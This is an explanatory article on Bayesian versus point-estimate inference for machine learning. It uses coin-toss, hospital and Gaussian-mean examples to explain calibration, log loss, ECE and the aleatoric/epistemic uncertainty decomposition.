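# Bayesian Posteriors and Point Estimates: What Each Says About a Model's Uncertainty

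## What maximum likelihood, MAP and the posterior each keep

Bayesian inference and point estimation are two ways of learning from data with a model that has adjustable numbers, called its parameters. The model may be a coin with an unknown chance of heads, a line with a slope and an intercept, or a neural network with millions of weights. Point estimation searches for one setting of the parameters that fits the data well and uses it for every prediction. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every possible setting and averages their predictions, giving more weight to settings that fit the data better. Nearly all neural networks in use are trained by point estimation, which takes far less computation. The main argument for Bayesian inference is that averaged predictions should have more trustworthy probabilities, though the extent to which this is true depends on the model, the amount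 of data and the quality of the computation.

### The formulas

Write θ for the parameters and D for the data, here n pairs of an input xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ. For a fixed θ the model gives each outcome a probability. If the examples are independent, these multiply to the likelihood, the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the whole data set:

p(D | θ) = p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

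The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the setting that makes this number largest:

θ̂_MLE = argmax over θ of p(D | θ)

Ordinary network training is mostly maximum likelihood estimation, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss to minimise. For classifiers, that loss is cross-entropy. For numerical predictions with Gaussian noise, it is squared error, up to scale, as Wilson (2020) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*.

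A Bayesian treatment adds a prior, p(θ), which is a probability distribution over parameter settings before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over settings after seeing the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and its job is to make the posterior sum to one. The maximum a posteriori estimate (MAP) is the peak of the posterior:

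θ̂_MAP = argmax over θ of [log p(D | θ) + log p(θ)]

Here p(D) drops out because it is the same for every θ. With a flat prior the second term drops out too, so MAP and MLE coincide.

Many people who have never chosen a prior have computed a MAP estimate, because weight decay, the habit of shrinking all of a network's weights slightly towards zero at each training step, amounts to one. Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation s for each weight, and then one gradient step of size α on minus the log posterior:

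−log p(θ) = ‖θ‖² / (2s²) + constant

θ ← (1 − α/s²) θ + α ∇ log p(D | θ)

The factor in front of θ is the weight decay, and a narrower prior means stronger decay. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that weight decay is equivalent to a squared penalty for plain stochastic gradient descent but not for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step separately for each weight. Their variant, AdamW, shrinks all weights at the same rate, which no plain squared penalty reproduces. A network trained with AdamW is therefore only loosely a MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) argues that the Gaussian-prior reading cannot explain why weight decay helps deep networks. That objection does not affect the two lines above, which only identify what the procedure computes.

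Predictions are where the methods part. A plug-in prediction inserts one estimate into the model:

p(y | x, θ̂)

The posterior predictive distribution averages over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The unweighted average of the predictions from settings θ₁, …, θ_S drawn from the posterior approximates the integral. Wilson describes the plug-in prediction as the special case in which an infinitely narrow spike at θ̂ replaces the posterior. He therefore considers MAP not Bayesian in any useful sense, despite its prior, because it still predicts with a single setting. A flat prior illustrates the difference, since it does not affect where the peak lies but can change the average a great deal.

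### What a single setting leaves out

A model fitted with a point estimate can still predict probabilities. A classifier trained by maximum likelihood outputs a probability for each class, and a regression model with a fitted noise level outputs a whole bell curve. But the point estimate doesn't record how many other parameter settings fit the data about as well, or what those settings would have predicted. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that an ordinary probabilistic predictor commits fully to one hypothesis, so its probabilities reflect randomness in the outcome but no doubt about the hypothesis. The MAP estimate adds a prior and takes the peak of the posterior, but as Søren Hauberg of the Technical University of Denmark says in his 2026 lecture *Bayesian deep learning*, "nothing changes in terms of uncertainty".

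A small invented example shows the loss. Suppose a hospital model estimates the chance that a patient will return within a month, and only three parameter settings are possible, all equally probable before training. After training, the posterior and each setting's predictions for two new patients are as follows.

| | Posterior probability | Patient 1 returns | Patient 2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
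| Setting A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Setting B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Setting C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Plug-in prediction (A) | | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Posterior predictive | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

MLE and MAP both select A, although its likelihood is only a third higher than B's, and the plug-in prediction for patient 1 is 0.9. The posterior predictive is 0.6. If patient 1 does not return, Bayes' rule cuts A's probability to 0.10 and raises C's to 0.525. That single observation lowers the plug-in prediction for the next patient of the same kind from 0.9 to 0.3, because the peak moves from A to C. The posterior predictive falls only from 0.6 to about 0.44. Whether or not patient 2 returns, the posterior stays the same, because all three settings gave that patient the same probability of returning.

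The two patients get the same posterior predictive probability, 0.6, but the settings disagree about patient 1 and agree about patient 2. Averaging over the settings removes this difference, so only someone with the posterior, or a set of draws from it, can see it.

The point estimate loses less when the posterior is more sharply peaked. With plenty of data relative to the number of parameters, the posterior concentrates, and the plug-in and averaged predictions become almost the same. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, note that it concentrates on the setting closest to the true distribution, which need not be close if the model family is a poor one. Neural networks are at the other extreme. Wilson cites work that found long valleys in the training loss, along which the loss hardly changes while the networks make meaningfully different predictions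 on test data. This is the situation of patient 1, and it is why Wilson, an advocate of averaging, expects it to help most in deep learning. Experiments have only partly supported that expectation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The difference between the two patients is usually described as one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if the right parameters were known, such as the noise in an outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is about which parameters are right, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may give even odds on both, but could settle only the second by checking a dictionary. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster who is very sure that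 the chance of rain is 50%, and who on another day puts it at 20% based on little data. A point estimate can record the 50% or the 20%, but not how sure the forecaster is of either figure.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the available measurements and the model family. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means once a learner may collect new kinds of measurement, since two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely when a second is added. In that case, what looked like noise was due to missing information. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives a similar example in which a straight line is fitted to quadratic data. The leftover error is irreducible, and hence aleatoric, if the model must be a straight line, but reducible if curves are allowed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty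 quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the division as a modelling convention. The convention is useful as long as one states the model family first.

A harder objection is that a posterior can express uncertainty only among the hypotheses in the chosen family. In *Position*, which makes the case for modelling the inputs as well as the outcomes, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on a standard set of small photographs and then mixed pictures of house numbers into the test images. The networks' disagreement, the usual proxy for epistemic uncertainty, was not systematically higher on the house numbers than on images like those in the training set. Their explanation is that disagreement measures doubt among the available hypotheses, so there is none to measure if all of them extrapolate confidently in the same wrong direction. A full posterior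 covers many more hypotheses than five networks do, but it is still limited to the chosen family.

### Calibration, log loss and ECE

Whether any of this improves predictions is an empirical question, and it needs a yardstick. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n predictions into M bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number nₘ of predictions in the bin:

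ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL), looks at one prediction at a time. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and one usually reports its mean:

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Giving 0.8 to the actual outcome costs 0.22, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. Both measures are better when lower.

A two-label classifier that is right on 90 of 100 images and gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 is accurate but badly calibrated. Its ECE is 0.09 and its log loss is 0.47, almost all of it from the ten confident mistakes. If it gave the same answers with confidence 0.90, its ECE would be zero and its log loss 0.33. A weaker classifier that is right on 80 images and always 0.80 confident also has an ECE of zero, but its log loss is 0.50, worse than that of the overconfident classifier.

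Real networks can also become more accurate while their predicted probabilities get worse. Guo and colleagues compared a small early network with a much deeper modern one on photographs in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in training such a network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss got worse. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

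Wilson attributes this overconfidence largely to the failure to average over settings. But ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier that is also a point estimate, was too cautious when Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested it in *Beyond Overconfidence*. Its accuracy was 86.2% and its ECE 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Averaging several settings can never give more confidence in the top answer than those settings have on average, so a posterior built from equally cautious networks would make this kind of miscalibration worse. Temperature scaling, which takes far less compute, divides the classifier's output scores by one number fitted on held-out data, and it brought ConvNeXt's ECE down to 0.016.

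Expected calibration error (ECE) takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For that reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) reported overconfidence separately in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Across all questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but most were underconfident on the easier question sets.

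ECE has a worse defect: an uninformative predictor can score very well on it. If one in ten patients at a screening clinic has a disease, a classifier that outputs 0.1 for everybody has an ECE of zero but can't tell the patients apart. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE can even favor a constant predictor over a perfect one. Suppose people's true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 gets an ECE near zero on a large sample. A perfect predictor, which outputs each person's true probability, gets at least 1/3 when ECE is computed without bins, because each prediction is then its own group and the outcome, 0 or 1, is always at least 1/3 away. Bins reduce the problem but don't remove it, because replacing a set of predictions by their mean never raises the score. Log loss ranks the two correctly,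 though narrowly, at 0.693 for the constant predictor and about 0.674 for the perfect one.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. It can be split into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to how poorly the predictions separate one case from another, and ECE measures only miscalibration. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) concludes that calibration measures should be used only to decide whether a system needs a recalibration step, not to judge how good it is. That is a little strict for comparing learning methods, where it matters what an improvement comes from, but an ECE reported without log loss or accuracy deserves suspicion, as does a comparison of ECE values between papers that bin predictions differently. For instance, Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Hekler and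 colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions.

### Why the average is hard to compute

The posterior predictive integral has an exact solution only when the product of the prior and the likelihood is a distribution of a known form. This happens for a coin's chance of heads and for a line with Gaussian noise. In a neural network, the likelihood depends on all the weights at once in a complicated way, and neither the predictive integral nor the normalising constant p(D) has a closed form. Trying every combination of weights is infeasible, because even ten values for each of 30 million weights, the size Wilson mentions, would mean 10 to the power of 30 million networks. MLE and MAP avoid the problem because they only need to climb to a peak, and p(D) does not affect where the peak lies. Averaging over the posterior for a large network requires an approximation, such as fitting a simple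 distribution around a trained network or collecting samples of the weights. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for sampling, reports that from a good starting point sampling now takes about as long as the training itself, though mostly for networks with millions of weights rather than billions.

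## A coin tossed three times

The average over the posterior has a short exact solution for a coin, so this example needs no approximation. Let θ be the coin's chance of heads, which may be any number from 0 to 1, and suppose that the coin lands heads three times in three tosses. The likelihood is θ × θ × θ = θ³, which is highest at θ = 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore 1.0, and the plug-in prediction is that the coin will always land heads. If the fourth toss is tails, the log loss is −log 0, which is infinite, and the average loss stays infinite however good the later predictions are. Three heads in three tosses is not a rare result, since a fair coin produces it one time in eight.

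The Bayesian calculation needs a prior. Take the uniform one, which gives every θ the same density, 1. The posterior is then proportional to θ³, and dividing by the area under that curve, 1/4, gives

p(θ | D) = 4θ³

This is the Beta(4, 1) distribution. Beta distributions have densities proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). Under a uniform prior, a is one more than the number of heads and b is one more than the number of tails. The posterior predictive probability of heads is the average of θ:

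p(heads | D) = ∫ θ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/5 = 0.8

A tail on the fourth toss now gives a log loss of 1.61 instead of infinity. After h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) for heads on the next toss, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The figure of 0.8 depends heavily on the prior, though. Someone who got the coin from a shop till would have good reason to start from a prior concentrated around one half, such as Beta(50, 50), and three heads would raise their probability of heads only to 0.51.

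### Why the MAP estimate depends on the scale

The posterior density 4θ³ peaks at the right-hand end, so the MAP estimate is 1.0, the same as the MLE. But there are other ways to write down a coin's bias. A common one is the log-odds, φ = log(θ / (1 − θ)), which is the scale on which a two-class neural network usually produces its output. To express the same posterior as a density over φ, one has to multiply by the rate at which θ changes with φ, which is θ(1 − θ):

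p(φ | D) = 4θ³ × θ(1 − θ) = 4θ⁴(1 − θ)

This is largest where 4θ³ − 5θ⁴ = 0, at θ = 0.8. With the same prior and data, the MAP estimate of θ is therefore 1.0 if one writes the model in terms of the probability and 0.8 if one uses the log-odds. On a third scale, an angle ψ with θ = sin²ψ, it is 0.875.

This happens because a density is probability per unit of length, and changing the scale changes the lengths. About 34% of the posterior probability lies between θ = 0.9 and θ = 1. That interval is short on the probability scale, so the density there is high. On the log-odds scale it runs from 2.2 to infinity, so the same 34% is spread over an infinite interval and the density must fall toward zero. The posterior predictive is 0.8 on every scale, because an integral adds up probability and doesn't compare densities. The MLE doesn't move either, since the likelihood is not a density over θ. The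 earlier remark that MAP and MLE coincide under a flat prior therefore assumes that the prior is flat on the scale where the MAP is computed. A prior that is flat on the probability scale has a peak at even odds on the log-odds scale.

For any Beta posterior, the peak on the log-odds scale is at θ = a/(a + b), which is also the posterior mean. This single number therefore reproduces the posterior predictive for the next toss exactly, with the same log loss and calibration. Some value of θ does this for any posterior, not just a Beta, because the prediction for one toss is a single probability. If only the next toss needs predicting, the posterior is useful only for finding the number 0.8.

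### Predicting several tosses together

The advantage appears when one asks about more than one toss. The probability that the next ten tosses are all heads is

∫ θ¹⁰ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/14 ≈ 0.29

whereas the plug-in prediction from 0.8 is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. One can also get 4/14 toss by toss. The first head has probability 4/5, and once it has happened the next has probability 5/6, then 6/7, and so on up to 13/14. Each head is evidence for the next one. With θ fixed at 0.8 there is nothing left to learn, so the tosses are independent. Both methods expect eight heads in ten, but the standard deviation of that count is 2.0 under the posterior and 1.3 under the fixed number. For ten tails in a row the posterior gives about one chance in a thousand, and the fixed number about one in ten million.

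A joint prediction covers several outcomes at once, and a marginal prediction covers one of them. Some decisions depend on the joint prediction. Suppose a ticket costs 85 cents and pays a dollar if the next toss is heads, and a player may keep buying tickets for as long as they like. With θ fixed at 0.8, every ticket loses 5 cents on average, so the player should not buy any. Under the posterior, there is a 48% chance that θ exceeds 0.85. The player can buy some tickets, watch the results, and stop if there are too few heads. In a long enough game, this strategy earns an average of about 4 cents per available toss, although the first ticket still loses 5 cents on average.

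*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a sharper version with two agents. One assumes that the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss. The other assumes that it either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, so no test on single tosses can tell them apart before the coin has landed. For ten tails in a row, however, the first agent's probability is about one in 59,000, while the second agent's is still 1/3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, in a constructed decision problem, predictions with the best possible marginal log loss lead to choices no better than random ones, while minimising joint log loss is enough for good decisions. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark that scores learning methods on marginal and joint predictions, clear differences between methods appeared once the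 score covered ten outcomes jointly.

### Eighty heads in a hundred tosses

The missing information is easier to see by comparison with a second coin that has landed heads 80 times in 100 tosses. Under the uniform prior, its posterior is Beta(81, 21).

| | 3 heads in 3 tosses | 80 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next toss is heads | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Posterior standard deviation of θ | 0.16 | 0.04 |
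| Probability of heads after one new tail | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Probability of ten more heads, from the posterior | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Probability of ten more heads, from the plug-in prediction | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The two coins have almost the same next-toss prediction, but one new tail moves the first coin's by 0.13 and the second's by less than 0.01. Someone who had kept only the number 0.8 would not know which adjustment to make. For the second coin, the plug-in prediction is close to the posterior's even when predicting ten tosses, because there is plenty of data. The counts of heads and tails completely determine the posterior here, so it takes very little storage, but a neural network's posterior has no such compact summary.

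### Splitting the entropy

The standard deviation works as a measure of doubt for a coin, but a classifier with a thousand classes and millions of weights has no single θ to take the standard deviation of. The usual substitute looks at the predictions and uses entropy, the log loss that a forecaster expects from a prediction if its probabilities are right. Call the entropy of the posterior predictive the total:

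total = −Σ_y p(y | D) log p(y | D)

If someone revealed θ, the entropy of the outcome would be that of p(y | θ). The average of this over the posterior is the expected entropy. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, and because p(y | D) is itself an average of p(y | θ), one can write it as

mutual information = ∫ p(θ | D) Σ_y p(y | θ) log [ p(y | θ) / p(y | D) ] dθ

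The inner sum is the extra log loss a forecaster incurs by using the averaged prediction when θ is the true setting. It is never negative, and the whole expression is zero only if every setting with nonzero posterior probability makes the same prediction. Researchers commonly take expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

For the coin with three heads, the total is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The expected entropy is

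∫ [−θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] × 4θ³ dθ = 5/12 ≈ 0.42

which leaves 0.08 nats of mutual information. The coin with a hundred tosses has nearly the same total, 0.51, but a mutual information of only about 0.005. A fixed estimate of 0.8 has a total of 0.50 and a mutual information of exactly zero. For the two hospital patients in the earlier example, whose averaged predictions were both 0.6, the mutual information is 0.15 for the patient on whom the settings disagreed and zero for the other.

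*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to consulting several doctors. They may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or each may confidently name a different disease, and a patient would probably act differently in each case.

### Whether the split measures the two kinds of uncertainty

*probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes the entropy split as standard practice. Critics accept its arithmetic but dispute the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considered a coin that nobody has tossed. A uniform distribution over θ usually represents complete ignorance, so one would expect the uncertainty about the first toss to be overwhelmingly epistemic. The split gives 0.72 bits of expected entropy and 0.28 bits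 of mutual information (0.50 and 0.19 nats), and so classes most of the uncertainty as noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit for a person who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails and finds both equally likely, even though that person knows a good deal about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses and is a poor measure of ignorance.

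The other term, expected entropy, is also a problem because it depends on beliefs about the coin and can be far from the coin's actual noise. Three heads lower it from 0.50 to 0.42 nats, although the coin has not changed. If the coin is fair, its true entropy is 0.69 nats throughout. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the supposedly irreducible part started high and fell as the training set grew in three of four cases. They also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. For someone who knows nothing, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two maxima are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, however noisy the coin is.

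The critique also objects that mutual information changes when a belief slides along the scale without getting wider. It gives 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85. The second figure looks like a slip, since the integral comes to about 0.043 bits, so the effect is real but small. Toure (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, notes that no single measure satisfies all five of the critique's properties that are relevant to epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, traces many of the difficulties to the attempt to describe a complicated object with single numbers. For the coin, one can look at the Beta curve instead.

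Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the loss used to score predictions should determine the uncertainty measure, so the disputed properties are constraints on the choice of loss. Log loss gives the entropy split, while squared loss gives variances. For the coin with three heads, squared loss splits a total of 0.16 into 0.133 of expected noise and 0.027 of variance in θ. Shifting a belief along the scale doesn't change its variance, so the complaint about shifts doesn't apply to this measure.

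The complaint about ignorance also applies under squared loss. For the untossed coin, the split is 0.167 noise and 0.083 epistemic uncertainty, so two-thirds of the uncertainty is again noise. The belief in two heads or two tails again has the largest epistemic term. Alamri and colleagues accept this consequence. On their account, disagreement depends on how far the individual predictions lie from their average, and a uniform belief puts most of its weight on predictions fairly close to that average. This definition is coherent, but it differs from what most people mean by not knowing.

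*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats the two terms as estimates. Expected entropy estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and mutual information estimates how far the total entropy would fall. The estimates are right on average if coins come from the prior, but they can be badly wrong for a particular coin. Suppose the three heads came from a fair coin. Unlimited tosses would raise the total entropy from 0.50 to 0.69 nats, whereas the estimated change was a fall of 0.08. The paper measures such errors on this same model, with a fair coin, exact posteriors and between 1 and 1,000 tosses. The errors could be large for small samples and shrank as the tosses accumulated. Mutual information was a better guide to how much the next toss would reveal about θ, which may be why it is useful for choosing data to label.

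Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty, as mutual information and as the part that more training data removes, contradict each other. Suppose one coin is fair, a second has either two heads or two tails, and all the training data come from the first. The uncertainty about the second coin is entirely mutual information (log 2, or 0.69 nats). No number of tosses of the first coin reduces it, but one toss of the second removes it. Young proposes specifying which kind of data one could collect before calling an uncertainty reducible. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues defend the distinction in much the same way.

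With neural networks, one has in practice only a few draws from an approximate posterior, which creates a problem the coin example doesn't have. If four of five networks are certain of one answer and the fifth gives 10% probability to another, the expected entropy is 0.065 nats and the mutual information is 0.033. The decomposition therefore counts most of the uncertainty as noise, even though it exists only because one network disagrees with the rest. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N draws the two terms constrain each other whenever expected entropy is at most log(2)/N. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose with more draws.

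The evidence on whether separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps in practice is mixed. The 2025 *Position* paper on language-model agents reports that estimators labelled aleatoric detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as those labelled epistemic, and that the two kinds predict disagreement between human annotators about equally well. Heiss and colleagues, however, got better predictions by adjusting the two separately. Their method scales the confidence of each model in an ensemble by one constant and the disagreement between models by another, with both fitted on held-out data. On text classification, it cut log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. It doesn't use the entropy split, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping the distinction than for measuring it with that split.

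Another way to handle ignorance is to replace the distribution over θ with an unweighted set of plausible values. For a person who knows nothing about a coin, the set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, the widest possible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, using identical predictions from the same networks. For the distribution, they gave each sampled prediction equal weight. For the set, they included every value between the lowest and highest predicted probability of each class, which would be 0.3 to 0.9 for the hospital patient on whom the settings disagreed. They used 14 benchmarks and six underlying models to test how well each approach identified predictions to withhold and inputs unlike the training data. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking depended on the uncertainty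 measure used. The differences were clearer for unfamiliar inputs than for withheld predictions.

A weakness of sets of this kind is that the lowest and highest values in a sample from the Beta posterior tend to move apart as the sample grows, because the posterior still gives some probability to values of θ close to 0 and 1 however many times the coin is tossed. A single extreme draw can therefore determine the width of the interval.

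## Estimating a mean and fitting a line

The prediction of 0.8 for the coin is the best one if coins come from the uniform prior used to compute it, but nothing so far has shown that it is better than some other number if they don't. For the mean of a normal distribution, averaging also has a guarantee that holds whatever the true mean is.

### When the prior is right

Suppose a mint makes coins whose chances of heads, θ, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone tosses 1,000 of them four times each. On average, 250 coins land heads on the first three tosses, because the average of θ³ is 1/4, and 200 land heads on all four, because the average of θ⁴ is 1/5. So 80% of the coins that started with three heads land heads on the fourth toss, which is the posterior predictive probability of heads.

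In general, if θ comes from the prior, and the data and the new outcome come from the model with that θ, then p(y | D) is the actual probability of y given D. So across all the data sets for which the posterior predictive gives an event a probability of 0.7, the event has a true probability of 0.7 each time and happens 70% of the time overall. The posterior predictive is therefore calibrated.

Since log loss is a proper scoring rule, the posterior predictive also has the lowest expected log loss. Any other prediction q(y | D) computed from the same data has an expected log loss higher by

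Σ_y p(y | D) log [ p(y | D) / q(y | D) ]

which is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions. Because log t is never more than t − 1, this sum is at least Σ_y [p(y | D) − q(y | D)], which is zero. After three heads, a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.044 nats more than 0.8 on average. The same fact makes it possible to train a network to output posterior predictions directly.

### Dawid's caution

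The argument above needs a prior that matches how the parameters arose, and forecasters can't check that using only their own probabilities. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who has one joint distribution over everything observable and conditions it each day on what has happened. He proved that if a rule using only information available the day before selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability one to the difference between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on those days converging to zero. The proof uses the zero expected value, given the past, of each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast. If the kth selected day's error gets weight 1/k, the running sum has a variance of at most π²/24 and converges, so the unweighted average of the errors converges to zero.

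The probability of one is the forecaster's own, so someone whose forecasts have been badly off for years must still be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would be so confident, and the result made him doubt coherence, the requirement that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that coherence is a very mild requirement, met even by a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. He also asked which finite run of days should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, and complained that Dawid was vague about this.

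Dawid advised treating one's own distribution like an outside statistical system, keeping it while it works and modifying or replacing it when its forecasts don't match what happens. He admitted that this breaks the rules of Bayesian updating and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

The check has to do more than compare overall frequencies. Suppose a coin repeats its previous result with probability 0.9. Laplace's rule, which treats the tosses as independent, gives forecasts that settle near 0.5. These match the overall frequency of heads, but 90% of the tosses that follow a head are also heads. Dawid proposed checking only the trials that follow a success to detect this kind of dependence.

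An adversary can ruin any forecaster's calibration by making it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. Belot (2013) went further in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proving that the sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical in a topological sense, although a Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. This is a problem for the claim that rationality requires forecasters to be certain of their own calibration. As Belot says, it matters little to a working statistician, because calibration over an infinite sequence is remote from practical questions.

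### Aitchison's theorem for a mean

John Aitchison proved in 1975 that averaging predictions over the posterior can improve them even if the true parameter wasn't drawn from the prior. Suppose someone measures a quantity μ with p components n times, with independent Gaussian noise of known variance σ² in each component, and wants to predict the next measurement. The mean of the measurements, x, is the maximum likelihood estimate of μ. In each component, x has variance v_x = σ²/n and the next measurement has variance v_y = σ².

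Under a flat prior on μ, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on x with variance v_x. The new measurement is μ plus fresh noise, so the variances add:

plug-in prediction: y ~ N(x, v_y)

posterior predictive: y ~ N(x, v_x + v_y)

The two have the same centre, and the posterior predictive is wider. The flat prior has infinite total area, so no one can draw μ from it and the guarantee for a correct prior doesn't apply. Instead, fix the true μ and compute each prediction's risk, which is its expected log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows μ. For a normal prediction centred on x with variance w, the excess log loss for a given x is

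(p/2) [log(w/v_y) + v_y/w − 1] + ‖x − μ‖² / (2w)

The average of ‖x − μ‖² over repeated samples is p × v_x, which gives

risk(w) = (p/2) [log(w/v_y) + (v_x + v_y)/w − 1]

Setting w = v_y gives the plug-in risk, and w = v_x + v_y gives that of the posterior predictive:

plug-in: (p/2) (v_x/v_y)

posterior predictive: (p/2) log(1 + v_x/v_y)

Since log(1 + r) is less than r for every positive r, the posterior predictive has the lower risk for every true mean, number of components and sample size. It also uses the best value of w, as setting the derivative to zero shows. The figures for a single component are as follows.

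| Measurements | Plug-in risk | Posterior predictive risk | Coverage of the plug-in 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 93% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00498 | 94.9% |

The last column is the chance that the next measurement falls within 1.96σ of x. The difference between that measurement and x has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n), not σ, so the plug-in interval x ± 1.96σ is too short. Multiplying its width by √(1 + 1/n) gives the posterior predictive interval, which contains the next measurement exactly 95% of the time for every μ.

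Averaging removes 31% of the plug-in's excess loss after one measurement, but only 9% after five and 0.5% after a hundred. The remaining excess loss comes from not knowing μ. The two risks differ by roughly p/(4n²), so the difference can still be considerable when there are many components and few measurements of each. With 1,000 components and five measurements of each, the risk is 100 nats for the plug-in and 91.2 for averaging.

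Getting this benefit doesn't require storing a posterior, because the posterior predictive here is the plug-in prediction with its noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/n. More generally, *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (Marchand and Sadeghkhani, 2017) describes how widening a normal plug-in prediction by a suitable amount always improves it under log loss, provided that the estimate's average squared error never gets arbitrarily close to zero. After one measurement, the best factor for the variance is 2, but any factor between 1 and about 4.9 beats the plug-in, so it is safer to overstate the uncertainty somewhat than to leave it out.

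Another way to repair the interval is the calibration bootstrap. It simulates many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and records where a simulated new measurement falls in the refitted model's predictive distribution. With five measurements, it would show that a plug-in interval needs a nominal level of about 96.8% to get 95% coverage. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, report that coverage error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n for plug-in intervals and 1/n² for the calibration bootstrap.

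### Where the flat prior stops being best

Under log loss, the flat prior's predictive is minimax, meaning that no other method has a smaller worst-case risk. *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) shows that when μ has one or two components, this predictive is also admissible, meaning that no other method does at least as well for every μ and better for some. With three or more components, it is not admissible. Fumiyasu Komaki proved in 2001 that the posterior predictive under the harmonic prior, whose density is proportional to ‖μ‖^−(p−2), then has a lower risk than the flat prior's for every μ.

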